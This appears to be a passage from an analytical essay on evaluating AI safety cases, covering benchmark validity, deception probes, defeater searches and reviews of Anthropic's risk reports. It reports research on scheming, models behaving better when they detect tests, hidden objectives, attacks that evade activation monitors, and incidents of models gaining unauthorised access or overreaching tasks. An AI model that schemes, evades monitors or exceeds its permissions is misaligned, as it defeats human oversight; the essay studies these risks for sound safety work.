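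Evidence about dispositions is harder to interpret, since a system can behave well because it lacks a bad tendency, because it recognises the test, or because it never met a situation that would trigger the tendency. Feakins and colleagues mention an experiment on scheming (secretly pursuing aims the developers don't share) by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Training the models to reason about written safety rules before acting cut the rate of covert misbehaviour from over 10% to under 1%. Because the researchers changed the training themselves, the experiment is good evidence that the training caused this large drop. But they also found that the models misbehaved less when they noticed they were being tested, and could not rule out that this explained part of the drop. The result is therefore much better evidence that the training lowers the rate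 of misbehaviour in these tests than that it removes the disposition.

The reason a safeguard works matters because it determines when the safeguard will stop working. For example, a filter that looks for the word "password" will do well on notes in English but fail when a customer's engineers write theirs in Polish.

Claims about people and surroundings are easy to leave out because they concern things the developer didn't build. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists disasters, from Three Mile Island to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which individual parts met their specifications or a small fault grew as the parts interacted. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a habit of drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. When other researchers analysed a prescription-monitoring system and a police face-recognition system with a wider boundary,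 they found hazards nobody had recognised before.

### Does a test measure what its name says?

Developers support many of these claims with test scores, but a score is evidence for a claim only if the test measures the right thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. People can't observe some properties, such as honesty, directly, and the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained in 1955 that the question of construct validity arises in all such cases. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies their explanation to AI.

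*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines predictive validity as the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome, which for an AI system is usually its performance in deployment. An instrumentalist can accept a test that has only predictive validity, but a realist who uses a test to support a claim about a mechanism also needs the test to have construct validity.

Suppose the coding agent's safety team writes 500 tasks that each contain a locked file, and measures the agent's "workaround tendency" as the share of locks it gets past. Over ten versions of the agent, higher scores go with more serious incidents among customers, so the test has predictive validity. But the score may mostly measure programming skill. More skilled agents get past more locks, and customers also trust them with more dangerous work. If the team then trains the agent to leave the locked files in these tasks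 alone, the score will fall, but the incidents may continue.

Something like this seems to have happened with BBQ, a set of questions that researchers use to measure social bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks, or standard tests, ranked 53 models. Tests of the same property should produce more similar rankings than tests of different properties. But the rankings from BBQ's accuracy scores were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ as their only bias test when they release a model, so a model that merely reasons better could look less biased.

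Among the 39 safety benchmarks in the study, those meant to measure the same property often ranked the models quite differently. Some agreed more closely with tests in the same format, such as multiple choice, than with tests of the same property. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement may mean that a test is bad, or that its designers had a different but reasonable idea of what "bias" or "refusal" means. Either way, a developer who cites one safety score needs to explain what the test's designers meant by the term.

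Tests can also do well on one kind of validity and badly on another. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined a public leaderboard of twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain the scores, found one general ability and no separate one for professional work. Yet three factors predicted models' scores on the professional benchmarks slightly better than one overall factor did. The structural result suggests that these benchmarks don't measure anything distinct, even though a single overall score seems to leave out information that helps predict performance on them.

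The predictive advantage was modest. It was based on the 96 model configurations that had taken all twelve tests, and it reversed when Zhu used a different family of statistical methods. Zhu also predicted scores on other tests, not performance in work for actual employers. The study is still a useful warning for regulators, because a developer who calls a test "validated" could be referring to either kind of evidence.

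*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. By Zhu's account, it found that only about 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

### Looking inside the model

A disposition that seldom affects behaviour might still leave traces inside the neural network. Interpretability researchers look for these traces by working out which internal computations produce a model's answers, often by changing numbers in the network to see how the answers change.

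A model's own explanation can be false even when its answer is right. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it found the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

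In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect deception in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on simple examples, such as statements the model made under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on harder cases, including one where the model hides insider trading. When they set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses.

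Those figures are impressive but less useful when deception is rare. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies contain 100 deceptions. The probe would catch about 97 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The researchers considered the probe's performance too weak for a robust defence.

The probe has its own construct validity problem. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued later in 2025 that researchers have too few examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. A probe that does well on staged deception may have learned to recognise role-play.

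Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by testing a model whose secret they already know. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the secret tried to find it, and three succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internals and training data. Some of the successful teams found important clues in the training data, so interpretability doesn't fully explain their success.

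The experiment is good evidence that auditors with enough access can find a hidden disposition that somebody has planted. But a safety case usually needs evidence that auditors found nothing because nothing was there. To provide it, researchers would have to know how often such audits miss dispositions that arise by accident, and they can't estimate that from one planted example.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, go further and state that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms. This is too strong as a general claim, because researchers have traced the causes of particular answers and checked them by intervening, but it is a fair description of dispositions that could appear in any of millions of different conversations. Lee and colleagues also include mechanistic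 evidence among the kinds that a safety case may use, so they evidently expect it to have some value.

A more fundamental objection is that, as with Simon's bridge, many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed this in 2024 by attacking monitors that read a model's internal activity. They searched for inputs that would make the model give harmful answers while its activity looked harmless. The monitors caught almost none of these attacks, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the researchers retrained a monitor after each attack, the attacker found a new way to evade it more than 70 times in a row. An ordinary user couldn't carry out those repeated attacks, because they altered the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, but the attacks show how many ways a model can produce the same harmful answer.

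Networks can also reroute a computation without any attacker. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed layers from a language model while it recalled facts and found that later layers typically restored about 70% of the original output. A researcher who removes a suspected mechanism and sees little change may therefore wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

The objection matters more for some claims than for others. "Blocked permissions cause workarounds" can be true whichever internal mechanism produces the workarounds, just as smoking causes cancer through many chemicals. A team can establish it by changing the blocks and observing whether the workarounds change. "The agent has no tendency to work around blocks" is a claim about every mechanism that could produce such a tendency. Finding and disabling one mechanism leaves any others in place, and nobody has a complete list of them.

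### Searching for defeaters

People find evidence for a claim more easily when they are looking for it, and the people who write a safety case usually want to release the system. Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning other people to find defeaters. They compare this to a trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because a prosecutor argues the other side.

In this scheme, the people who wrote the safety case criticize it first, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking what the most likely reason was. Colleagues who didn't work on it then do the same, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. After each stage, the developer changes the argument or the system to address what the critics found.

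Outsiders can notice things that insiders miss. One external review of a missile defence system found that it might launch by accident, and a participant said this was partly because the reviewers had no wish to confirm that the system was safe. The comparison with a trial is imperfect, though, because a prosecutor can usually compel witnesses to give evidence, while an outside reviewer may see only what the AI company chooses to share.

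In Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues use to write and check safety cases, a claim counts as unsupported from the time someone raises a defeater until someone answers it. So does every claim that depends on that claim, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. If critics prove a specific counterclaim, the original claim counts as false. For example, a developer may rely on a successful test of its emergency shutdown. Evidence that the company ignores its own emergency procedures is a defeater, because the test is then no longer good evidence of what would happen in a real emergency.

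A large safety case may attract more doubts than the team can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues advise starting with those that are likely to be correct, would most damage the argument and are easy to check. Some doubts will remain, and the developer has to describe them and explain why the risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a doubt should only restore reviewers' earlier confidence or raise it above that level.

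### Seven claims and 95% confidence

Confidence in a whole argument can be low even when each claim in it looks solid. Barrett and colleagues calculated this effect for a small part of the cyberattack template, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within another five, and the developer to shut the system down within one more. Each step needs evidence and a supporting assumption about that evidence. A further assumption connects the steps to the main claim, for a total of seven components.

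If the components are independent and the claim needs all of them, its probability is their product. For 95% confidence in the claim, with equal confidence p in each component,

p⁷ = 0.95

p ≈ 0.9927.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. Seven components with a doubt of 1 − p each leave a total doubt of at most 7(1 − p), so

7(1 − p) = 0.05

p ≈ 0.9929.

Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues tried lower figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence on monitoring, revision and shutdown, along with imperfect confidence in the assumptions. Multiplying the confidence levels gave 20% confidence in the claim, and adding the doubts gave 0%. A full safety case has many more components, and with 50 of them, each would need about 99.9% confidence.

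These percentages measure confidence in the argument, not the risk itself. A reviewer may be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in a million. The other 5% is the chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk could be slightly or enormously above that limit.

The requirement is less severe if the components are not independent. At the extreme, if all seven are true or false together, 95% confidence in each is enough. Barrett and colleagues note that monitoring, revision and shutdown may depend on the same staff and budget, which would make them succeed or fail together to some extent. (Adding up the doubts gives a safe lower limit on confidence whether or not the components are independent.)

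They also caution that their result applies to arguments in which every component is necessary. A developer could instead offer two separate arguments for the same claim. If each has an 80% chance of being sound and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%.

Assuming that the arguments fail independently is generous. When programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, the versions' failures were correlated. Two arguments that both rely on the model not recognising tests could similarly fail for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues also suggest including a probability in the safety claim and justifying that number, so that the developer doesn't have to defend an absolute statement such as "no unacceptable risk".

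Splitting one vague claim into ten precise ones probably improves a safety case, but multiplying the ten probabilities will usually make the case look worse. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, allow reviewers to adjust the figures to correct for this, which brings back the subjective judgement that the numbers were supposed to reduce. They recommend calculating confidence this way mainly for less critical systems. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the figures easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

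A regulator could reasonably use these calculations to find the weakest parts of an argument without taking the final percentage literally. In the example, the developer should clearly work first on monitoring, which is at 60%.

### The comparison with aircraft

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have missed a practice of older industries, where engineers start collecting evidence about how a product works before it is finished. They distinguish the "assurance" tradition, which comes from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, from the newer "alignment" work by Clymer and colleagues, AISI and others. In their view, alignment safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft, whose safety comes from design. Manufacturers do fire birds into engines, but such tests are only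 part of the evidence that the designers dealt with the hazards.

The criticism challenges one reason researchers give for using safety cases, which is that dangerous industries have long used them. If AI developers adopt the name but leave out the hazard analysis and the design history, those industries' experience gives no reason to expect the method to work for AI.

Feakins and colleagues argue that developers should start work on safety before training. Their example is the danger that a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The developer traces this ability to information in the training data, which is too large to clean completely. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further training because refusals are unreliable, and names a person who must accept or reject the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues also dispute a suggestion in the alignment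 literature that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue that the more dangerous and opaque a system is, the more it matters whether the organisation around it is careful.

This is good advice about keeping records and thinking ahead, and it would especially help with claims about people and surroundings. The comparison with aircraft is weaker for claims about the model itself, because there is no theory of design for trained models comparable to the one aircraft engineers have. Before anyone builds a wing, an engineer can calculate the load at which it will break. AI developers choose the data, training method and network size, then run tests to find out what they have made. Lee and colleagues say that developers discover a model's capabilities after training rather than engineering them line by line.

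Developers can remove dangerous chemistry from the training data, and this will probably help, but nobody can calculate by how much. They can measure the effect only by testing the finished model, and Feakins and colleagues consider such tests insufficient evidence by themselves. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this difficulty, since they expect formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification, to struggle with large neural networks.

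Bloomfield and Rushby explain how understanding a design lets aircraft engineers infer more from testing it. By themselves, n hours without a failure give only an even chance of another n. But if engineers have examined the design closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n likely. So 10,000 hours of testing can justify the first 100,000 hours in service, and experience in service can justify the years after that. AI developers can run the same tests, but they have no comparable grounds for being 95% confident that a system contains no faults.

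Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust AI components as little as possible and surround them with simpler parts that people understand. Their example, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), is automatic emergency braking in a self-driving car. A radar and a few equations can prevent the car from hitting whatever is ahead at motorway speeds, even if nobody knows why its neural network failed to see it. But the brakes will sometimes engage unnecessarily, which could cause a collision from behind.

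The company with the coding agent could similarly have ordinary software make a backup before any deletion. The safety case would then depend much less on the agent's dispositions and more on a short program that a reviewer can read in an afternoon. This works for harms that somebody can define in advance and a simple program can recognise. No short program can recognise a subtle security flaw in code the agent has written, so the company would probably have to use another AI model to look for it. Reviewers would then need evidence about that model's mechanisms too.

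## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports on whether its own models could contribute to a catastrophe. They are the fullest public attempt to argue that an AI model is safe based on its capabilities and tendencies. The reports can be read as leaning realist, because they consist mostly of claims about mechanisms and because Anthropic rates the risk in words, such as "very low", that no incident count could confirm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports, usually agreeing with Anthropic's conclusions but objecting to parts of the reasoning.

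### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Its subject was sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, or copy itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic examined nine such pathways and made three general claims:

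- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially if they take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone instructs it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, though it may still misbehave in rare cases.

Anthropic cited test results and everyday blunders as evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable. The blunders included mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and attempts to receive payments through account numbers the model had made up. Anthropic also ran three tests of whether the model could do something harmful without leaving clear evidence. The model generally did badly, although Anthropic was not confident that it had brought out the model's full ability. The evidence about the model's goals came from an audit of its behaviour, monitoring,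 and trials with models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

These claims are more reassuring about elaborate plots than about harm that takes only one action. A plot requires many steps to succeed in secret, and a model that often makes mistakes would probably give itself away. Anthropic was least able to rule out a leak of its own secrets, which is also the pathway furthest from a direct catastrophe.

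Anthropic left most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use out of its report because it wanted an argument that would also cover later models of similar ability. An instrumentalist would have started with that evidence. The report also contains no overall probability, because Anthropic did not think it understood the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on one.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a risk report rather than a safety case because "safety case" might have implied that Anthropic had brought the risk below a level fixed in advance, whereas they were only describing the risk as they saw it. Working with the reviewers led them to revise their account of the threats substantially, and it contributed to changes in training that should make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They thought more time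 could have settled some disagreements with the reviewers, but they preferred not to delay publication.

METR saw unredacted drafts, interviewed employees and asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions that mattered most. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic improved the report in the meantime.

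One remaining complaint was that "complex tasks" is vague. METR suggested that Anthropic state the task length beyond which the model could no longer hide what it was doing, so that testers could check it. METR also wanted to know which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. The realist standard needs commitments like these in advance.

### When a clean test result is evidence

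Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February widened the subject to all the company's models and to four dangers: sabotage, automated research, and two kinds of chemical or biological weapons production. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". The argument concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and now had four general claims:

- Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals that the model pursues consistently.
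- A broad set of tests and investigations found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- It is too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards.

METR assessed these claims as they appeared in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a separate document on the same model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the tests had found nothing and that the model was too limited to do ambitious harm, and it mostly agreed about training. It was "uncertain" whether the model could have hidden dangerous goals from the tests.

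That uncertainty reduces the value of the clean test result. Suppose reviewers start with a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals. A model without them always passes, and a model with them passes only if it manages to hide them. If it has a 10% chance of hiding them, a clean result lowers the reviewers' 5% to

0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

If it has an 80% chance of hiding them, a clean result lowers the 5% only to about 4%.

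METR had specific reasons for doubt. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it might have missed more. Anthropic had not specified how often, or in what ways, a model would have to misbehave before anyone should suspect dangerous goals. It also made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

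METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. So the reviewers of a mostly realist argument relied partly on the incident record. A few weeks is a short record for a rare harm, and sabotage may only contribute to a catastrophe much later. Records also omit incidents that nobody notices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a misconfigured test in January, but that Anthropic discovered this only in August. METR's remark was still accurate because it was about public use.

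### Learning from earlier models

The reports also draw on experience with earlier models. Anthropic reasons that those models were too limited to hide dangerous goals through months of heavy use. Nobody saw signs of such goals, so the models probably didn't have them. The new model comes from a broadly similar training process, so it probably doesn't have them either.

This argument relies partly on a track record, but the record is relevant only if similar training produces similar dispositions, which is a claim about mechanism. METR thought the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were large enough that good behaviour by the older model gave no strong assurance about the newer one. It suggested that Anthropic support the claim with experiments showing that comparable changes had left behaviour much the same.

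The argument weakened further in April, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives less weight to earlier models because the jump in ability was bigger than between previous releases. It also draws on experiments in which researchers tried to create misaligned models from Claude Sonnet 4 and found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. But those models were much less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence in the comparison.

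A long history of safe models is therefore least useful just after a large improvement, when a developer needs it most. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about relying on a developer's earlier products applies here too.

The April update also shows how an explanation can reveal risk that an incident count would miss. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far, yet rated its risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so Anthropic assessed the two separately. If a new model is half as likely to make an attempt but four times as likely to succeed, the risk doubles. Someone who only counted incidents would have seen better behavior than in previous models and might have lowered the rating.

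Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors made Mythos Preview significantly dangerous, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Three days later, a revised version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarified that one of its stress tests had covered only a key component of the monitoring system. Small corrections like this matter to a realist, because testing one component gives weaker evidence that the safeguard works than testing the whole system.

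### A conclusion that survived its argument

In the February report, Anthropic also rated the risk from models that automate research as "very low". Very fast research could upset the balance of power between countries, or add to the harm from a model with dangerous goals. Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of how its employees used Opus 4.6, that the model was far from being able to automate the necessary work.

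METR (2026) judged in May that this part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. It also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and its earlier research had found that people's answers to similar surveys were poorly calibrated. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample. METR also pointed out that the argument left out the possibility that a model could greatly accelerate AI research before it could automate all of it.

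METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. METR also reviewed a revised version of the section and still found the support inadequate (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

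A reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it without contradiction. Suppose the developer of the coding agent argues that the agent can't delete customers' backups because six engineers have never seen it do so. If a reviewer checks the permissions and finds that the agent has no access to the backups, the reviewer should accept that the agent can't delete them but reject the developer's argument. When an argument fails, the credibility of its conclusion depends on the remaining evidence, which here was fairly good.

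A realist regulator would have sent this part of the report back, because Anthropic submitted it without good evidence for its main mechanism claim, that the model lacked the necessary ability. An amended version that included METR's evaluations might have passed. The original would also have failed the instrumentalist standard, because "very low" is not a forecast anyone can score. Anthropic could have forecast that nobody would report Opus 4.6 automating a key field within six months. That forecast might well have come true, but it would not have beaten a baseline of no change.

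The failed argument matters most for the next model, because METR's evaluations were evidence about Opus 4.6 and provide little evidence about a more capable successor. A better survey, or a measure of how much AI was already accelerating Anthropic's research, might have given earlier warning. METR recommended both improved surveys and other evidence to serve as a leading indicator.

### Eight claims and three factors

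Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers models up to 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. Its argument about misalignment is the most elaborate in the series. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. It separately considers harm from pathways missing from its list and from misalignment that someone plants deliberately, and argues that both are small.

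The remaining risk comes from three kinds of misalignment. Some is already known. Some may be unknown and pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour in most situations. Some may be unknown but appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

chance that it exists × harm it would do if unchecked × chance that safeguards fail.

Known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic has to argue that it would do little harm and that safeguards would probably catch it. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so its case depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely.

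The table sorts the report's eight claims by their content about mechanisms and lists a forecast that could test each one. The sorting and the forecasts are interpretations and do not come from Anthropic.

| Claim in the August report | Mechanism it concerns | Forecast that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A missing capability | Scores on harder tests after extra training |
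| Known misalignment would do little harm | A mild disposition | Number and severity of known kinds of incident over six months |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | A missing disposition | None that would show much, though one discovery would refute the claim |
| Unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts would do little harm | A rare disposition and limited capability | Number of new kinds of serious misbehaviour that staff discover |
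| Safeguards would probably stop harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A working safeguard | Share of staged attempts that monitoring catches |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from pervasive misalignment | A safeguard under much worse conditions | Results of exercises with models trained to misbehave |
| The list of threats is sufficient | No important missing cause | Share of later incidents that fit the list |
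| Risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low | People and safeguards | Whether a red team can plant it unnoticed |

Experience with earlier models mainly supports the claims about unknown misalignment. These claims are also the hardest to score, because a long period without a discovery is expected both from a harmless model and from one that hides its misalignment well.

The claim about covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing, matters far more than its place as one of eight suggests. If models have that ability, the absence of warning signs is weaker evidence that they are harmless, and safeguards are also more likely to fail. Multiplying separately estimated factors can then give much too low a figure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it has them, the chance of unknown misalignment is 10%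 and safeguards fail 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the figures are 1% and 10%. On average, the chance of misalignment is 1.9% and the chance of failure is 17%, which multiply to 0.32%. The correct chance that both occur is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.89%,

almost three times as high. Anthropic uses words instead of numbers for most of these levels, so a reader can't check whether it has allowed for this.

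Anthropic acknowledges much of the problem, listing stronger covert capabilities and sudden changes in larger models among the limitations of its argument. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken its behavioural evidence.

### Why Anthropic raised the rating

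| Report | Main model | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Yet Anthropic wrote that its evidence could still plausibly support "very low". At first sight, this looks like an instrumentalist decision in which bad results outweighed an explanation the company still thought was sound.

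However, no forecast had failed, because Anthropic had not said in February how many incidents it expected or how many would change the rating. The incidents were also at most precursors to a catastrophe, so their relevance depends on whether they share a cause with something worse. Anthropic initially told Congress in a letter that the incidents were better understood as the result of a misconfiguration than as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a complaint about this letter by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who notes that Anthropic later retreated from that position. The incidents were mostly evidence about safeguards if the misconfiguration was the whole explanation, but they were also evidence about dispositions if the models were too willing to pursue a task beyond its proper limits.

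Raising the rating can be reasonable even if none of the eight claims is clearly false, because surprising incidents are a reason to trust the whole argument less. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 90% chance that its argument is sound. If it is, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and if it isn't, the chance is 1 in 100. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11%.

If the incidents lower the chance that the argument is sound to 70%, the overall chance becomes

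0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.31%.

The risk almost triples, although the argument's own estimate is still 1 in 10,000. On this reading, the incidents made Anthropic's explanation less certain but did not replace it. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Anthropic also lost some confidence in one supporting argument, that severe misalignment rarely appears unless someone trains for it.

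This was probably the right decision, and it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. One weakness of the method is that nobody outside the company could have predicted what would change the rating. Another developer could call the same incidents configuration errors and leave its rating unchanged. An instrumentalist would ask Anthropic to set the number and severity of incidents that would trigger a change. A realist would ask which of the eight claims each incident weakens, and by how much. The April update has a section on observations that could change the assessment, so Anthropic had already accepted the principle of identifying them.

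The August report also describes a failure that an incident count would have missed. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not work for eleven months on platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 contractors had held 133 million conversations there. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use.

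By the rule of three, 133 million harmless conversations would be strong evidence that misuse is rare if the users were typical of the public. They were vetted contractors, who are much less likely to include someone who wants a weapon. The February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. Its conclusion that misuse was very unlikely may well have been true of the platforms, but not because the filters were working. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. The higher misalignment rating was based on the same kind of inference.

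### METR's later reviews

In October, METR reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say its comments led only to minor changes and did not change their conclusions. thezvi summarizes METR's view as challenging the methodology but still affirming that the risk is low.

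Anthropic had also asked one of the models under assessment to review the report. iXBT writes that Mythos 5, with access to internal documents, called the report mostly candid but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record justified. The model also objected that the public version omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A model's praise is poor evidence when its own honesty is in question, but people with access to the record can check its specific criticisms.

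METR had much better access for its November review of the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic shared a private version and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

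That disagreement matters in practice even though both sides consider the risk low, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if the developer notices it has been crossed while there is still time to prepare. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since the February report, so readers can't directly compare the two assessments. A regulator could partly address this by having the developer apply both the old and new thresholds in at least one report, much as OpenAI could have run its old simulation alongside the new one.

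## What happens when the deployment changes

The models METR judged in its November review were already four months old when the review was published. A safety case describes a system at one date. Afterwards the developer retrains the model, customers give it new tasks and permissions, and attackers learn more about it. Any of these changes can make a good forecasting record irrelevant or a true claim about a mechanism false. Realists have the advantage before a change, because someone who knows what causes incidents can work out which changes matter. Once the new deployment is running, incident counts are often the quickest way to detect errors in the realists' causal account.

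### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, large statistical models of national economies were forecasting the near future well, and economists also used them to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that forecasting well was no evidence that a model could compare policies. People act on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect, so equations fitted under the old policy may fail under the new one.

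One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output to be high when inflation is high. In Lucas's account, suppliers see the price of their own goods rise but can't tell at once whether all other prices are rising too. They partly mistake general inflation for extra demand and produce more. In simplified form,

output above normal = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

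Suppose k is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. In years when inflation is 4%, output is 1% above normal, and an economist who studies those years will find a dependable relationship between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 4% permanently, suppliers come to expect 4%, and the gain in output is 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0.

The company with the coding agent could make the same mistake with approval prompts, which ask the user to confirm a risky action. Suppose users who see five prompts per session read them carefully and reject 80% of the dangerous actions. If the company raises the number to 50 and still assumes users will reject 80%, it will probably be wrong, because people who see 50 prompts start approving them without reading them.

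Lucas also explained how forecasters could have this problem and still be accurate. They kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors, which works well for the next few months even if the underlying relationships are drifting. Short-run errors can then be small even when uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects is unlimited. Similarly, a developer that re-estimates its incident rates after every release may be well calibrated for next month but have no idea what a new kind of customer will do.

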